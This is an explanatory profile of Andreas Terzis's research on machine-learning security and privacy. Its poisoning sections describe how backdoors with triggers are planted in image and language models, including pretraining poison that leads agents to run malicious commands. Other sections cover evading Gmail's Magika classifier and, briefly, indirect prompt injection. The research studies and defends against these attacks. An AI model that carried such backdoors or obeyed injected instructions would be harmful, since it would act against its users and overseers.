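# Andreas Terzis on privacy, unlearning and prompt injection in language models

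## Terzis's career and his work on poisoned training data

Andreas Terzis is a computer scientist at Google who works on the privacy and security of machine learning. He and various co-authors have studied how outsiders can corrupt the data that AI systems learn from, how much those systems memorize particular examples, and how a mathematical limit called differential privacy can reduce that memorization. He has also co-written work on making a system "unlearn" something and on indirect prompt injection, where instructions hidden in an email or web page redirect the AI assistant that reads it. Much of this research tests datasets and products that people already use, and some of their maintainers changed them as a result.

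Terzis worked on computer networks before he turned to machine learning. In June 2009, Stanford introduced him for a talk as an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University, where he led the Hopkins InterNetworking Research Group and studied wireless sensor networks, which link small low-power measuring devices by radio. Terzis writes on his personal page that he was an associate professor there before he joined Google.

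Google Research lists his next papers. In 2013 he co-wrote one on packetdrill, a tool for testing network software, which the team used to find and fix 10 bugs in Linux. Another paper that year reported a 23% cut in average delays on Google's network, achieved by sending some data twice so that a lost packet no longer stalled a web page. A 2016 study used 270 billion packets to measure traffic policing, the practice by which internet providers drop traffic above a set rate.

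Terzis's undated personal page describes him as head of a group at Google Research that works on privacy and security for machine-learning systems. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) lists him at Google DeepMind as of October 2025. In *Google's Approach to Protecting Privacy in the Age of AI* (2025), which he wrote alone, Terzis argues that privacy and usefulness do not inherently conflict, and that products are better when developers build privacy in from the start.

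A model is a program that developers fit to examples instead of writing rule by rule. The examples are its training data, and fitting means adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the model that determine its outputs. A prompt is the text that someone gives a language model to work on. Security researchers also state a threat model, which is what they assume an attacker knows and controls. These assumptions matter because a stranger who can post text on the web poses a different problem from one who has a copy of the parameters.

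### Poisoning an image model

Data poisoning means planting or altering training examples so that the trained model misbehaves. Earlier researchers mostly attacked datasets checked by hand, and had trouble explaining how an attacker would get past the checkers. By 2021 developers were training image models on captioned pictures scraped from the web without human review. In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) measured how little poisoned data it takes to make such a model misbehave. The two wrote the paper alone, and ML Anthology, an index of research papers, lists it under ICLR 2022, a major machine-learning conference.

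They attacked CLIP, a design from OpenAI that learns by matching pictures to captions. One part, *f*, turns an image into a list of numbers, and another, *g*, does the same for text. Training adjusts both so that the inner product ⟨*f*(*a*), *g*(*b*)⟩, which measures how well the two lists line up, is large for an image *a* and its own caption *b*, and small for mismatched pairs. To classify a new picture, a user writes a short description of each candidate category and picks the one whose list lines up best with the picture's. In the threat model, the attacker can add a few captioned images to the training data but cannot control how the model is later used.

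Carlini and Terzis trained the model on Conceptual Captions, a set of 3 million captioned images from the web. They first tried to make it put one chosen picture into one chosen wrong category out of 1,000. Three poisoned images, or 0.0001% of the data, achieved this 40% of the time. They then planted a backdoor, a behavior that stays dormant until a trigger appears in the input. The trigger was a checkered patch covering less than 1% of a picture, and the aim was to make the model misclassify any picture that contained it. With 300 poisoned images, or 0.01% of the data, the attack succeeded in 50% of test cases. Comparable attacks on hand-labeled datasets had needed to poison about 1% of the data. The poisoned models did no worse than clean ones on ordinary pictures, so a routine accuracy test would not have revealed the poisoning.

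Carlini and Terzis kept the number of poisoned images at 300 while varying the size of the dataset from 50,000 to 3 million, and the strength of the backdoor barely changed. This result looks more important now than it probably did then. With only 75 poisoned images, the backdoor kept its strength up to about a million examples and then weakened. Larger models were also easier to backdoor. A model with one million parameters never learned the trigger, while one with 30 million learned it every time. These models are tiny by present standards, so the experiment could only hint that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the dataset. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026) credits the paper with laying the groundwork for later attacks, including ones on models that many parties train jointly.

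### Getting poison into a web-scale dataset

All of this work assumed that an attacker can get images into the dataset. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) tested that assumption. Terzis was one of its nine authors.

Many large image datasets are published as lists of web addresses with captions, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage the maintainers from distributing copies of the images. Everyone who wants the dataset downloads the images from those addresses, whose contents can change after the list is published. If an owner lets a domain name lapse, an attacker can register it and choose what its addresses return. The team called this attack split-view poisoning because a later downloader may get a different image from the one the maintainer saw.

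Controlling at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of entries each, would have cost $60 a year at 2023 prices. COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day of its release, because it had taken nearly a year to compile and some domains had already lapsed. To find out whether anyone still downloaded such datasets, the researchers bought six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets, logged the requests and answered each one with an error message. In six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also looked for signs that someone had already used this attack and found none.

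This attacker is weaker than the one in the 2021 paper, who could also write the captions, so the team simulated the attack on a private copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 images, 0.00025% of the total, made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

The paper's other attack concerns Wikipedia, which publishes periodic snapshots of its articles for reuse. Volunteers usually revert vandalism quickly, but a bad edit made just before a snapshot stays in that snapshot permanently, and the schedule was predictable. Without editing any articles, the researchers estimated from public edit histories that an attacker could have slipped changes into 6.5% of English Wikipedia. They conceded that bans and limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker below that figure.

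The researchers proposed defending against split-view poisoning with cryptographic hashes, short fingerprints that change if a file changes at all. The maintainer publishes a hash for each image, and the download tool discards any image that doesn't match its hash. Six of the ten datasets now include hashes, and the researchers added the check to the most popular download tool. Three datasets released after the paper first came out still had no hashes.

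The hash check gives complete protection, but it discards most of the surviving dataset because of harmless changes. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched their original hash. Websites routinely resize and re-compress pictures, which changes the hash. A fingerprint that tolerates such changes would keep those images, but an attacker can craft a different picture that matches it.

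For Wikipedia, the team suggested taking articles in random order, or holding each snapshot back for a day so that it could include trusted editors' corrections. Neither measure would catch an edit subtle enough to look right to a human reader. The team had no comparable remedy for a general crawl of the web, because there is no trusted original to compare a page with.

### How many poisoned documents a language model needs

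Both papers reported poison mainly as a percentage, but *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the number of poisoned documents needed stayed nearly constant as models and their training sets grew. Percentages had made language models look fairly safe, since even 0.1% of a very large training set is more text than most attackers could plant. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more clean text. They tried to plant a crude behavior, producing gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 worked at every model size, although they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

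This confirmed the 2021 hint at a much larger scale, for one simple behavior. Souly and colleagues measured the gibberish right after pretraining, the first and longest phase of training on general text. Commercial models are then trained further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and the study left open whether a backdoor planted in pretraining survives that training.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) took up that question in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Terzis's earlier co-authors Carlini and Matthew Jagielski, who had by then moved to Anthropic, also worked on the paper. The team poisoned only the pretraining text, trained the models further on clean data, and tested whether the resulting agents, which can run commands on a computer, would run a malicious one. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the attack succeeded in 13% of tests on a model with 0.6 billion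 parameters and about 92% on one with 4 billion. A test counted as a success if any of 32 attempts worked.

Those figures are for a trigger that appears in the user's request. When the attacker had to inject the trigger, the largest model's rate was about 10%, and in a single run with 2,500 poisoned documents it was 1.4%. The 0.1% dose corresponds to roughly 500,000 documents. So 250 documents is a poor estimate of how many an attacker needs to make a finished agent take a harmful action, though even 1.4% is worryingly high if that action is running the attacker's code.

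In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) returned to the problem of how an attacker could get text into training data. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words that trained BERT, a language model from 2018, but it makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training set. So Graf and colleagues studied public comment sections across the web, simulating planted comments without posting anything on live sites. About 3.4% of pages had comments, 71.9% of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to discard poor text. Multiplied together, these rates give 0.13% of pages, about twice Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3.

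They also planted a preference for one company over another and found that later training on clean data weakened it more in larger models. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the effect, and one with 709 million kept under 15%. This seems to conflict with the result of Hu and colleagues, whose backdoors grew stronger with model size. A vague preference and a triggered command may behave differently, and neither team trained a model close in size to the leading commercial ones.

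Attackers may also gain access to the smaller datasets that developers use for fine-tuning, the later training that adapts a model to a task. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs on an agent with 4 billion parameters. Fewer than 750 poisoned examples never produced a backdoor, even when they made up about half the data, and attacks commonly succeeded from about 1,000. Clean data helped to hide the attack instead of diluting it, because it taught the model to behave normally when the trigger was absent.

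*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found a similar but odder effect, in which a planted habit of answering in German first became more frequent and then less frequent as the poisoned share of a fixed-size training set grew. One model trained only on 15,000 poisoned examples never showed the habit. Adding clean examples eventually weakened the effect of 500 poisoned ones, but the effect of 1,500 persisted alongside 400,000 clean ones. The number of poisoned examples therefore matters most, but the number needed depends on the behavior, the model and the stage of training.

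### Fooling a model inside Gmail

An attacker can also attack a finished model without touching its training data, by making small changes to an input until the model gets it wrong. Researchers call the altered input an adversarial example. Nasr and colleagues, ten authors including Terzis, looked for a case where adversarial examples would matter in a working product and found one in Gmail's malware defenses.

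Running every scanner on every attachment would be too slow, so Gmail first identifies the file type and passes the file to a scanner built for that type. Magika, a small model that reads 1,536 bytes from the beginning, middle and end of a file, does part of this identification. If Magika misidentifies a PDF, the PDF scanner may never check it. Google had also released Magika publicly with the same parameters Gmail used, which made the most generous threat model realistic, since attackers could practice on an exact copy.

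Changing 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases across seven common file types, and the files still worked. For Gmail as a whole, the team reports a single demonstration, in which they sent a malicious PDF to a second account of their own with Gmail's permission. They had to change the file further to get it past Gmail's other checks, and those changes might also make a recipient less likely to open it.

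The obvious defenses only partly worked. When the researchers retrained Magika from a different random start and kept the new parameters private, an attack developed on one copy still succeeded against another 35% of the time with 10 bytes changed. Attackers could regain most of their lost success rate by training several copies of their own and looking for changes that worked against all of them. Training the model on adversarial examples helped against small changes, but in the strongest version it lowered ordinary accuracy from 99% to below 90%, which would misroute many files in a service that handles billions of emails a day.

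The defense that worked scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the model reads them, using one round of the standard encryption method AES. More rounds would hide more from attackers, but they would also hide the patterns that Magika relies on. Against the defended version, an attacker who had trained 512 copies of the model had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has put the defended version into Gmail.

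The 20% applies to attackers who lack the key. An attacker who obtained both the key and the parameters could still fool the model, and one who changed a large number of bytes at random could sometimes fool it too. Nasr and colleagues admit that counting bytes is an imperfect measure of difficulty, because nobody inspects a malware file by eye and a criminal loses little by changing a thousand bytes instead of ten. They wanted Magika to stop being the weakest part of Gmail's defenses, not to make it impossible to fool, which a decade of research on adversarial examples has not achieved for any model.

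## How much models reveal about their training data, and how to limit it

Terzis has also studied what outsiders can learn from a model about its training data. Models can reveal this data because of memorization, which means retaining particular training examples beyond the general patterns they share with others. A language model can complete a proverb because thousands of documents contain it, but if it completes a stranger's phone number, it has probably memorized the number. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman gave an informal test, under which a model has memorized an example's label if removing the example from the training data would noticeably change the model's chance of producing that label. He also argued that models may need some memorization to handle rare cases accurately, so removing all of it could make them less accurate on those cases.

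### Telling members from non-members

Membership inference means judging from a model's behavior whether a given example was in its training data. This is a mild attack, since the attacker already has the example and learns only one fact about it. That fact can still be sensitive, for instance if the training data came from patients with a particular disease. Membership inference is also a useful test of how much a model reveals, because if nobody can tell whether a document was in the training data, nobody can extract the document from the model either.

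The simplest version uses the model's loss, a number that is low when the model confidently gives the right answer. Training pushes the loss down, so the attacker guesses that examples with low loss were members. Terzis and five colleagues tested this attack in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), using a model that classifies small pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset. The attack was right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. On the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, where it was most confident, it was right only 48% of the time. It could identify some non-members but could not reliably identify any members.

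The team concluded that average accuracy is the wrong measure of an attack. They compared two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about anybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first puts anyone at real risk. The team therefore proposed reporting the share of members an attack identifies (the true-positive rate) when the share of non-members it wrongly calls members (the false-positive rate) is very low. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the simple loss attack found 0% of members.

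Their own method, the likelihood-ratio attack, allows for the fact that some pictures are easy whether or not the model has seen them. The attacker trains many "shadow" models on similar data, half of them with the target example and half without. Each shadow model assigns some probability *p* to the right answer. The attacker converts it to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which follows a bell curve fairly closely, and fits one curve to each group of models. The last step is to query the real model and compute

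Λ = (likelihood of the observed value if the example was in the training data) / (likelihood if it was not).

A large Λ means the example was probably a member. With 256 shadow models, the attack found 8.4% of CIFAR-10 members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, while the best earlier attack found 2.2%. Its average accuracy was 63.8%, hardly better than the useless loss attack's. Unusual pictures, especially mislabeled ones, were the easiest to detect.

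*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that researchers still widely regard LiRA as the best attack at very low false-positive rates when the attacker sees only a model's outputs. It is less clear how well LiRA works on large language models. Carlini and colleagues identified 1.4% of training examples at a 0.1% false-positive rate with a small GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, but they had trained it on the same text 20 times. Developers of large models usually make only a few passes through a much bigger dataset, which probably leaves fainter traces of each document. Few attackers could afford to train hundreds of copies of a model that costs millions of dollars to train once. Verbatim output doesn't prove that a model trained on a passage either, because a good model can sometimes complete a passage it never trained on, as Diwan,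 Wang and Alabi point out in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*. In 2026, a claim that a particular document helped train a commercial chatbot deserves more caution than the results on images suggest.

### Removing the exposed examples

If unusual examples are the most exposed, a developer might delete them and retrain. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues, including Terzis, tested this idea in *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022). They trained 200,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures and scored each picture by how often the likelihood-ratio attack correctly judged whether a model had been trained on it. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed pictures, trained new models on the rest and repeated the attack.

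At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the attack originally found 1.5% of members. The team expected this rate to fall to 0.1% after the most vulnerable pictures were removed, because those that remained had been much safer than average. It fell only to 0.6%, because removing one layer of vulnerable pictures exposed another that had been safe in the first round. The team named this the onion effect.

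The team ruled out several other explanations. Noise was not the cause, because a second, independent round of scoring picked out 4,974 of the same 5,000 pictures. Nor was the smaller dataset, because removing 5,000 random pictures barely changed the attack's success. The team also tested whether the deletions had freed up room for the model to memorize other pictures, but filling the gap with 5,000 mislabeled pictures from another dataset did not protect the rest. The results fit the idea that a few very odd pictures can shield a similar but less odd one from the attack. For ten strongly affected pictures, removing 25 chosen neighbors caused more than half as much added exposure as removing all 5,000.

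This matters for deletion requests, which privacy laws in several places let people make. The team retrained from scratch, so the deleted pictures could not have influenced the new model, but deleting them still made other pictures easier to detect. The effect was largest for near-duplicates. For the five pictures most affected by the removal of duplicates, deleting one or two copies raised the attack's advantage over guessing by 42 percentage points on average. One person's deletion could therefore expose somebody else, and an attacker could request deletions to expose a chosen target. Most people would be affected much less, since removing 25 chosen neighbors of a randomly picked picture raised the advantage by only 8 points. The paper tested only small image models, not language models.

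### Differential privacy

A developer can instead limit what the model learns from every example, without trying to guess which ones are at risk. Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced differential privacy in 2006 as a mathematical limit on how much one example can change the distribution of a computation's results. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce many different models. Let *M* be the training procedure, *D* and *D′* any two datasets that differ in one example, and *S* any set of possible results. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, in every such case,

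Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

The number ε limits the factor by which one example can raise the probability of any result. That limit is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 7.4 at ε = 2, and almost 3,000 at ε = 8. The other number, δ, allows for cases that exceed this limit, and developers keep it tiny.

The usual way to train a model under this limit is DP-SGD, a noisy version of ordinary training. At each step, training computes a gradient for each example in a batch, which is the direction and distance that example would move the parameters. DP-SGD shortens, or clips, any gradient above a set length, adds the gradients together and adds random noise. Clipping limits the effect of any one example, and the noise hides the effect that remains. Each step leaks a little information about the examples, and an accounting method combines these leaks into a final ε.

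### Auditing the promise

Privacy auditing means attacking a training procedure to measure how much it leaks at least, and comparing that with its promised limit. The link to membership inference follows directly from the definition. Let *S* be the set of trained models for which an attacker would answer "member". If *D* contains the example and *D′* does not, then Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] is the attack's true-positive rate and Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] is its false-positive rate, so

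true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

With ε = 2 and a negligible δ, no attack can find more than about 0.74% of training-set members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With ε = 8, the definition of differential privacy allows an attack to find nearly all of them at the same rate, so ε = 8 guarantees very little protection on its own.

An auditor rearranges the inequality to get ε ≥ ln((true-positive rate − δ) / false-positive rate). Suppose an attack finds 30% of members at a 1% false-positive rate and δ is negligible. Then ε is at least ln 30, or about 3.4, before allowing for statistical error. To allow for it, the auditor uses the lowest plausible true-positive rate and the highest plausible false-positive rate. The result is only a lower bound on ε, and a weak attack will produce a low bound even if the model leaks a lot.

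In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) used an audit to refute a published claim about Backpropagation Clipping, a training method reported to reach 98.9% accuracy on handwritten digits at ε = 0.21. That result would have beaten the state of the art by a factor of 30. They trained 100,000 models on the standard digits and another 100,000 with one mislabeled digit added. Their attack classified the extra digit as part of the training data for 4,922 of the models trained with it and 174 of the others. Even with a generous allowance for statistical error, ε had to be above 2.79.

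The cause was a coding mistake that made the noise too small by a factor of the batch size, 4,096. The developers accepted the finding. Adding the right amount of noise makes the model much less accurate. The auditors noted that training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence.

Even 1,000 training runs are infeasible for a large model. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, with Terzis as last author, reduced the number needed for an audit to two. Their attacker watches every update, adds an artificial gradient to some of them and checks whether each noisy update points partly in that gradient's direction. Each step therefore provides an observation, whereas earlier audits got only one from a whole training run. Because the auditors know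 the distribution of the noise, they can also calculate how often rare, revealing outcomes would occur without having to observe them.

For a CIFAR-10 model with a guaranteed ε of 8, this audit measured 7.09, while the best earlier method reached about 5. The standard calculation is therefore close to the truth for an attacker who sees every update. Such an attacker is realistic in federated learning, where many devices train a shared model by exchanging updates instead of raw data. The audit also detected a planted bug that raised ε from a claimed 1.27 to 1.57, while older methods missed the same bug even when it raised ε to 2.17. It would probably miss some other mistakes, such as biased batch selection. In a separate test, the team clipped the gradients but added no noise, and found practically no privacy.

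Most attackers see only the finished model. Nasr and colleagues could measure an ε of only about 1.6 with that access, against a promised 8, and less on other datasets. Either the finished model leaks less than the calculation allows, or the attacks are too weak to show the leak. Steinke, Nasr and colleagues (2024) looked for an estimate between the two numbers in *The Last Iterate Advantage*, which appeared at ICLR 2025. Terzis was again the last author.

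They assumed that an example pushes the model in the same direction, by the same amount, each time training uses it. Suppose training runs for *T* steps, uses the example in each step with probability *q*, and adds noise with variance σ². The attacker's problem is then to distinguish

Binomial(*T*, *q*) + Normal(0, σ²*T*) from Normal(0, σ²*T*),

that is, the number of times training used the example plus the accumulated noise, from the noise alone. For a CIFAR-10 model with a standard ε of 8, this gave 6.34, and an actual audit gave 1.7. The team also fine-tuned Gemma 2, a Google language model, on a set of conversations. Cutting the batch size from 2,048 to 512 raised the standard ε from 8 to 26, but the estimate stayed at 6 and the audit at about 2. Large batches are expensive, and these results suggest that much of their benefit exists only in the proof.

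The estimate is not a guarantee, however. Steinke and colleagues built artificial cases, which they consider very unlikely in practice, where the leak exceeds the estimate. In one, the final parameters preserve a record of every training step, and the leak matches the full standard ε.

*Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Annamalai and De Cristofaro, 2024) gives a stronger reason for caution. It lets the attacker choose the model's starting parameters. With a promised ε of 10, the audit measured 6.95 from the finished model after training on 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, and 4.96 after training on the full dataset. At least part of the gap therefore came from weak attacks, and a developer who measures 1.7 should not advertise that figure. Few attackers can choose the starting parameters, although anyone who fine-tunes a downloaded model starts from parameters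 that somebody else chose.

Audits also remain hard to run well. *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (2025) examines audits that need only one training run. These use little compute, but for some algorithms they seem unable to reach the true ε, however much data the auditor collects. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes a continuing gap between the stated guarantees of privacy software and the protection it delivers. It proposes a debugging tool that looks inside the program, because tests of inputs and outputs alone work poorly on long chains of components.

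### VaultGemma and the problem of repeated facts

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from the start with DP-SGD. Sinha and McKenna's announcement, *VaultGemma* (2025), lists Terzis among the direct contributors, and the technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), names him in its acknowledgements. Training with DP-SGD from the start matters because private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data, not what the model memorized earlier.

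The privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or word fragments). To test for memorization, the developers took about a million samples of training text, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it produced the next 50. They found no matches, even when they allowed a 10% difference. Every earlier Gemma model they tested had reproduced some of its training text.

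This protection greatly reduces quality. VaultGemma scored 11.2% on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, against 39.8% for Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size without the protection. GPT-2, from 2019, scored 6.0%. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text, VaultGemma scored 39.1%, below GPT-2's 47.9%. Google says VaultGemma performs roughly as well overall as ordinary models from five years earlier. Some of the gap with Gemma 3 may come from training recipes, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 recipe. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found a similar loss in factual accuracy. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, Gemma 3 1B 50.4% and GPT-2 39.1%.

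A more basic objection is that a guarantee for one sequence does not protect a fact that appears in many. Protection fades quickly because each sequence removed multiplies the allowed factor by e^ε, so the factor for *k* sequences is e^(*k*ε). With ε = 2, it is 7.4 for one sequence, about 22,000 for five and 1.2 million for seven. Seven is a realistic worst case because the developers' sampling could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee counts each copy separately. Most sources, however, supplied a document fewer than three times.

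Sinha and McKenna acknowledge that VaultGemma will generally be able to supply a fact that many training sequences contain, and that a guarantee covering all of a user's data would be better when developers can tell which data belongs to which user. Developers can rarely tell this from web text, since a person's address may appear on pages that other people wrote.

Diwan and colleagues, who work outside Google, tested VaultGemma on 14,460 passages that each appear at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, including the second half of a cryptographic hash, a string of characters that a model could not guess from general knowledge of language. Llama 3.2 1B, a model of about the same size trained without differential privacy, completed 10.7%. Differential privacy seems to have reduced the copying of repeated text by a little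 under a third, but the remaining rate is far above the zero that Google measured in its own test.

The two results don't conflict, because Google mostly sampled text that was unlikely to be repeated, and the guarantee did not cover repeated text. The researchers also tried 200 prompts asking for contact details, and two answers matched real people. Without access to the training data, they could not tell whether the model had memorized those details.

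### Sharing private text instead of a private model

Sometimes an organization needs only a safe substitute for sensitive text, for example to build or test a product. *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation* (2024), which Google Research lists among Terzis's publications, describes a way to produce one without training a model on the sensitive data. The method puts real examples in an existing language model's prompt and applies differential privacy to the choice of each next token. Language models already pick tokens partly at random, and this randomness has the same mathematical form as a standard privacy mechanism, so the method can use it as part of the protection. The privacy guarantee covers only the generated text, and anyone who runs the system still handles the originals.

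Every token chosen this way uses up some of the privacy allowance, so earlier systems could generate fewer than ten examples at reasonable privacy levels. The new method also has the model make a prediction without the sensitive examples. When that prediction is good enough, the method takes the token from it without using any of the allowance, which helps most with structured data, where much of the text is predictable. Together with a tighter privacy analysis, this raised the output to thousands of examples, enough to fine-tune another model. The results still fall short of private fine-tuning, which uses its allowance only once, during training, and can then generate any amount of text.

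## The argument that machine unlearning fits policy goals poorly

Developers have to apply differential privacy during training, but people often object to the use of their data after a model is finished. Since 2018, Article 17 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, has let people demand that companies delete their personal data, with some exceptions. A company can easily delete a record from a database, but a model contains no such record, because training mixes the influence of each example with that of all the others across the parameters. The company could scrap the model or train a new one without the person's data, but both are drastic responses to a single request, and thousands of people might make such requests.

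Machine unlearning began as a search for ways to remove chosen training data from a model without the expense of retraining it. Researchers now also use the term for keeping unwanted content out of a model's outputs. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that these are different goals, and that neither delivers what policymakers tend to expect. They also warn that Article 17 of the GDPR may not apply to trained models. Machine-learning researchers often assume that it does, but lawyers are still debating the question.

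Terzis is one of several dozen authors, a mix of computer scientists and legal scholars. He is not among the eight first authors or the two project leads. He is 20th of 37 authors on the version that Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) published under the same title at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The paper is a position paper, so it relies more on examples and other people's results than on new experiments.

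### Removal and suppression

Removal aims to erase the influence of chosen training data on the parameters. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) gives the usual definition, where *D* is the training data and *F* is the part to forget. Exact unlearning turns a model trained on *D* into one with the same distribution as a model trained from scratch on *D* without *F*. A common approximate version applies the inequality from differential privacy to the unlearned model and the retrained one, in both directions. When ε and δ are small, nobody can reliably tell the two models apart.

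Retraining from scratch automatically meets the exact definition of unlearning, and researchers often call it the gold standard. Structural methods provide the same guarantee with less computation by preparing for deletions before training. SISA, for example, splits the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each, so a deletion requires retraining only the model whose shard contained the deleted data. Developers can't apply this method to a model already trained in the ordinary way, and it still requires a great deal of computation at the scale of a large language model.

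Approximate methods usually edit the trained model's parameters and come with a proof that the result resembles a retrained model. These proofs depend on assumptions that large models rarely satisfy. According to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), most of the theory covers models with few parameters and mathematically simple training problems, and the accuracy of most unlearning methods is still poorly understood.

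Suppression aims to keep chosen content out of a model's outputs, regardless of what its parameters contain. Developers can train the model further to make it less likely to produce the content, edit particular associations in it, or leave it unchanged and filter its prompts and answers. None of these methods guarantees that the content will never appear, but they take little computation. *Forget Me Not?*, a 2026 law review article by Hutson, Whitney and Conrad, cites an experiment that took about one hour on a graphics processor to make a model with seven billion parameters "forget" Harry Potter, compared with 184,000 such hours for the original training.

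Researchers disagree on how to classify that experiment. Hutson and colleagues class it as approximate retraining, Yoon and colleagues as knowledge editing, and Bogen and colleagues cite it among suppression methods. A regulator who hears that a company has "unlearned" something therefore can't tell what the company did.

Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term "unlearning" for removal. They point out that many benchmarks reward a model for failing to answer questions about the forgotten material, so a model that refuses everything scores very well. A model retrained without that material would still get some of the answers partly right from its remaining data. They also describe tests by Pawelczyk and colleagues in which existing methods often failed to remove behavior planted by poisoned examples, even when given exactly those examples to forget. Unlearning is therefore not yet a dependable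 way to undo the poisoning attacks that Terzis and his co-authors studied. *Forgetting Similar Samples* (2026) likewise reports that existing methods are inconsistent with the original definition of unlearning.

### Five mismatches

Bogen and colleagues describe five ways unlearning methods fall short of people's goals for them. One is that suppression does not remove data. A filter that blocks a person's name may satisfy a rule about what users see, but the person's data still shapes the model's parameters, and somebody who gets around the filter may recover it. If a law requires deleting the data itself, a filter probably won't satisfy it.

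Removing data does not prevent similar outputs. CommonCanvas, an image generator, was trained only on Creative Commons-licensed pictures. Its training data contained no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it did contain people's own photographs of him, from places like Disney World. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model draws a recognizable version of him. Similarly, a model that has seen many phone numbers can still produce one that its developer deleted, but this is a weaker example because the odds of hitting a particular number by chance are tiny.

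This removal was arguably incomplete, because Mickey was still in the photographs. Yoon and colleagues similarly argue that a correctly unlearned model should still give an answer if the remaining data supports it. Even on this view, somebody has to decide how much to remove. Deleting only the official pictures leaves the photographs, but deleting everything that might help to draw Mickey Mouse could mean deleting other cartoon mice too.

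The third mismatch is between a model and its outputs, which also depend on the prompt. Suppose a developer retrains a model without any of one person's records, and a user then types in that person's address and age. The model could still harm the person's privacy by inferring a health condition from what it learned about similar people.

Changing a model also can't control what people do with its correct and harmless answers. For example, a model might explain a single harmless chemical reaction to someone who already has the rest of a dangerous recipe.

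Finally, unlearning has side effects. Removing some facts can change a model's answers about seemingly unrelated ones. *Technologist Roundtable* (Gray and Smith, 2025) summarizes a meeting where experts warned that unlearning information about bioweapons could make a model worse at science generally, or even at writing essays. The privacy onion effect is another example, since deleting some pictures made others easier to detect.

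### Copyright, privacy and safety

US copyright protects a work's expression, not its ideas or facts. An output may infringe if it is "substantially similar" to a protected work, which courts decide case by case. There is no formula for similarity that a filter could apply, so a filter that catches copies of one drawing of Mickey Mouse may miss copies of another. The law also allows fair use, which can cover parody and commentary. Whether a use is fair depends on its purpose and its effect on the market for the original, and an unlearning method has no information about either. A filter also has to recognize Spider-Man to block him, so a company may be unable to remove him from the whole system even if it removes him from the model.

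Retraining a model without an artist's work would be weak evidence in court of whether the original model copied her. A company accused of copying could show that the retrained model produces the same sort of picture and argue that her work was not the cause. Bogen and colleagues call this reasoning tempting but incorrect, because copies or imitations of her work may remain in the data. The artist's opposite argument, that the pictures change once her work is gone, is also weak, because two models trained on identical data can answer the same prompt differently. Training many models with and without her work would average out that randomness, as the membership inference experiments did, but few litigants could afford it.

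Removal suits privacy better than it suits other policy goals. If someone complains that a company used her data without consent, retraining the model without that data may settle the complaint, even if the model can still make guesses about her. But the company must first find the data and decide whether a request to delete her pictures covers family photographs or a crowd scene with her in the background.

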